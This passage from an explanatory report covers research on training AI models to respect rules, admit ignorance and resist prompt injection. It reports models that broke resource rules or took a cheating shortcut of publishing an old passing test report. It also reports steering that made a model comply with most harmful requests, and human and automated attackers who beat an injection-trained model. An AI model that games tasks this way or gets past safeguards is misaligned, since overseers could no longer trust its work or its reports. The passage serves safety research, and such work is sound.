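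Transfer in the other direction was stronger. Models trained only on the two resource tasks, the budget and the outside service, were tested on releasing a piece of work after its owner changed the rules for evidence and approval. The penalised model finished without a violation in 89.1 percent of runs, compared with 67.2 percent for the untrained model and 53.1 percent for the model trained on reward alone. All three completed all of the work. The penalised model also did better than the untrained one when Shen set the same problem in warehouses, financial settlement, manufacturing and public services.

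The penalty worked less well once a model had learned to cheat. Shen took a model already trained on reward alone and continued training it with and without the penalty. On the outside-service task, the model still broke the rule in 34 of 48 runs with the penalty, compared with 44 without it. Using the penalty from the start had led to only 4 violations in 48 runs, though on a different set of tasks.

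Shen measured reward, work and broken rules, but not dangerous text or false answers to users, so the study can't show whether this training reduces content harms. The repair task comes close to false output, because publishing an old passing report for a program that has since changed makes a false claim about the program. The model trained against that shortcut respected budgets slightly better than the untrained model, but the difference is too small to be evidence of a common remedy.

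The penalty requires code that recognises each violation during training. Developers can often use the same code as a permission check in the finished system, which would block the violation outright. Training is therefore mainly useful for its effect on rules that nobody has turned into code, and the evidence on that effect comes from one 4-billion-parameter model in simulated workflows.

### Training against false output

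Son and colleagues found that refusing a request and admitting ignorance have much in common, even inside a model. However, the two need different training examples. Every model should refuse a request for a nerve agent recipe, so developers can label that request once and reuse the label. Whether "I don't know" is the right reply to a question about a rare drug depends on what the particular model has learned. Developers have to check this before labeling the question, for instance by asking it several times and checking the answers, and later training can make the label wrong.

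The reward also has to make guessing unattractive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and an admission of ignorance earns 0. A model that has a probability p of being right gains from answering only if

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model scores best by always guessing. If the penalty c is 9, answering raises its expected score only when it is more than 90 percent likely to be right. A hospital might want a high threshold for questions about doses and a low one for newsletter name suggestions. Refusing the nerve agent request requires no such threshold, because the accuracy of the answer is not the issue.

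Making a model more truthful can even make it less safe. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, worked with Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from 2024. They trained a small add-on to produce wrong answers, which gave them a direction in the model's activations associated with false output. They then steered the model the opposite way, with increasing strength:

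| Steering away from false output | Correct on TruthfulQA | Unsafe answers on AdvBench | Unsafe answers on StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Strength 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Strength 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| Strength 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At the highest strength of the method for increasing truthfulness, the model gave correct answers nearly twice as often on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but it also gave unsafe answers to most of the harmful requests in AdvBench and StrongREJECT. Two other such methods had similar side effects.

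Mahmoud and colleagues traced the problem to the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. Some of the heads that contributed most to false answers also contributed to refusals, so suppressing them reduced both. When the researchers disabled 20 of these shared heads, the model complied with many more harmful requests.

However, this is not evidence about training a model to admit ignorance. The researchers define truthfulness as giving correct answers while withholding as little harmless information as possible, so their methods push the model towards answering, and it unsurprisingly refuses less. Rewarding "I don't know" pushes a model away from answering. When Kabir and Tiganj did something similar, fabrication fell but compliance with harmful requests hardly changed. Neither result suggests that reducing false output will also reduce dangerous output.

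The trade-off also seems avoidable. Mahmoud and colleagues identified a subspace S of the activations associated with refusal and removed the part of each training update g that lay within it:

g′ = g − Π(g)

where Π(g) is the projection of g onto S. Ordinary fine-tuning on common-sense questions had raised unsafe answers on AdvBench from 0.8 to 9.2 percent. With this correction the rate was 0.6 percent, and accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose from 34.8 to 36.5 percent. The corrected version also used 200 harmful prompts in training that ordinary fine-tuning did not, so the correction may not deserve all the credit. Even so, the method keeps safety from getting worse while the model learns something else, which is a more modest achievement than improving both.

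### Teaching values instead of rules

All these methods train a model on particular requests or rules. The alternative is to teach general values and leave the model to work out what they require. OpenAI's updated Model Spec, published on 29 October 2026, takes this approach with five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Together, these values cover every failure discussed here. According to Newsroom America's summary, minimising harm includes accounting for an action's foreseeable consequences, and honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms. A new subsection explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. An agent with these values would refuse to give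 the nerve agent recipe, admit that it had not found the dose, and leave a user's emails alone when she had asked only which ones she could delete.

The last example is the best argument for training on values. The user never stated the limit, so a permission check had nothing to enforce and a developer could not have trained the model on that exact rule. An agent will meet many such limits in a day. Training on values might also reduce the problem with documents, by leading a model to respect a company's intentions and therefore follow its payment policy wherever the policy appears.

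The evidence that this works is mostly indirect. *IH-Challenge* and *Shortcuts and Boundaries* both found that models can learn something broader than their training tasks. But those tasks were narrow and graded by code, so the models learned from rewards and penalties without being told why the rules mattered. Some transfer is therefore possible without teaching reasons, but these results don't show whether teaching them would increase it.

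Khursheed and colleagues came closer to testing values with their short constitution. It reduced cheating on text tasks but not on the coding tasks that rewarded cheating. A written principle may therefore have little effect when the rest of training rewards the model for ignoring it.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec. The company is exploring new training methods to help models absorb the principles.

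The choice of training examples may matter as much as the training method. The main new criticism in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is that many of the Spec's new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations support the same response. Such examples can't teach a model what to do when its values conflict. Suppose a doctor on duty asks the hospital's AI assistant for an unconscious patient's record but is not on the access list. Preventing harm and serving the doctor's intent both favour opening the record, while the hospital's rule forbids it. A model trained only on overdetermined examples would have to guess which consideration should take priority.

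The Spec also keeps its chain of command and OpenAI's firm safety boundaries, but the hospital's access list is not one of those boundaries, so the model would have to infer from the chain of command and the context how much weight to give the list.

### Lower rates without a guarantee

The main objection to relying on broad training is that it makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out. The three models where refusal training worked best still made tool calls on 28 to 51 percent of harmful requests. Shen's penalised model still broke the rule in one run in twelve on the kind of task it was trained on. By contrast, a correct permission check blocks every attempt to open the wrong record through the route it covers.

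Perfect test scores do not remove the difference. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate p that is plausible at the 95 percent level satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n. A model that passes a thousand tests could therefore fail three times in every thousand uses, which would mean 30 failures a day at a hospital whose assistant handles 10,000 conversations daily. The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the tests, but attackers will try inputs that differ from them.

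*IH-Challenge* shows that a model's measured robustness depends on who is attacking it. After training, GPT-5-Mini had a perfect score on the internal injection test, which used a fixed set of attacks. Guo and colleagues also hired 127 people to attack the model on the training tasks, offering bounties for success and letting them keep revising their attempts. These attackers succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks before training and 11.7 percent after it, and made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 on average, up from 33). When the researchers trained another model to attack the defended one, the attacking model's success rate kept rising.

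The objection is decisive for records and payments, where a precise check is possible. It is weaker where no such check exists, as with medical advice or an unstated limit in a request. In those cases, a lower rate of failures may be the best result available, and training can also reduce how often a guard model or a human reviewer has to catch one.

Guo and colleagues tested whether extra safeguards still help after training. Repeating the important instructions at the end of the prompt, or having a second model rewrite the reply, had made the original model more robust while slightly reducing its ability. On the trained model, such measures added little robustness, reduced ability more, and sometimes made both worse. A monitor that checked each finished reply worked better against the human attackers, reducing their success rate from 11.7 percent (about 31 of 265 tasks) to 7.1 percent (19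 of 268), though some of the difference may be due to chance. The monitor also slowed the automated attacker's progress.
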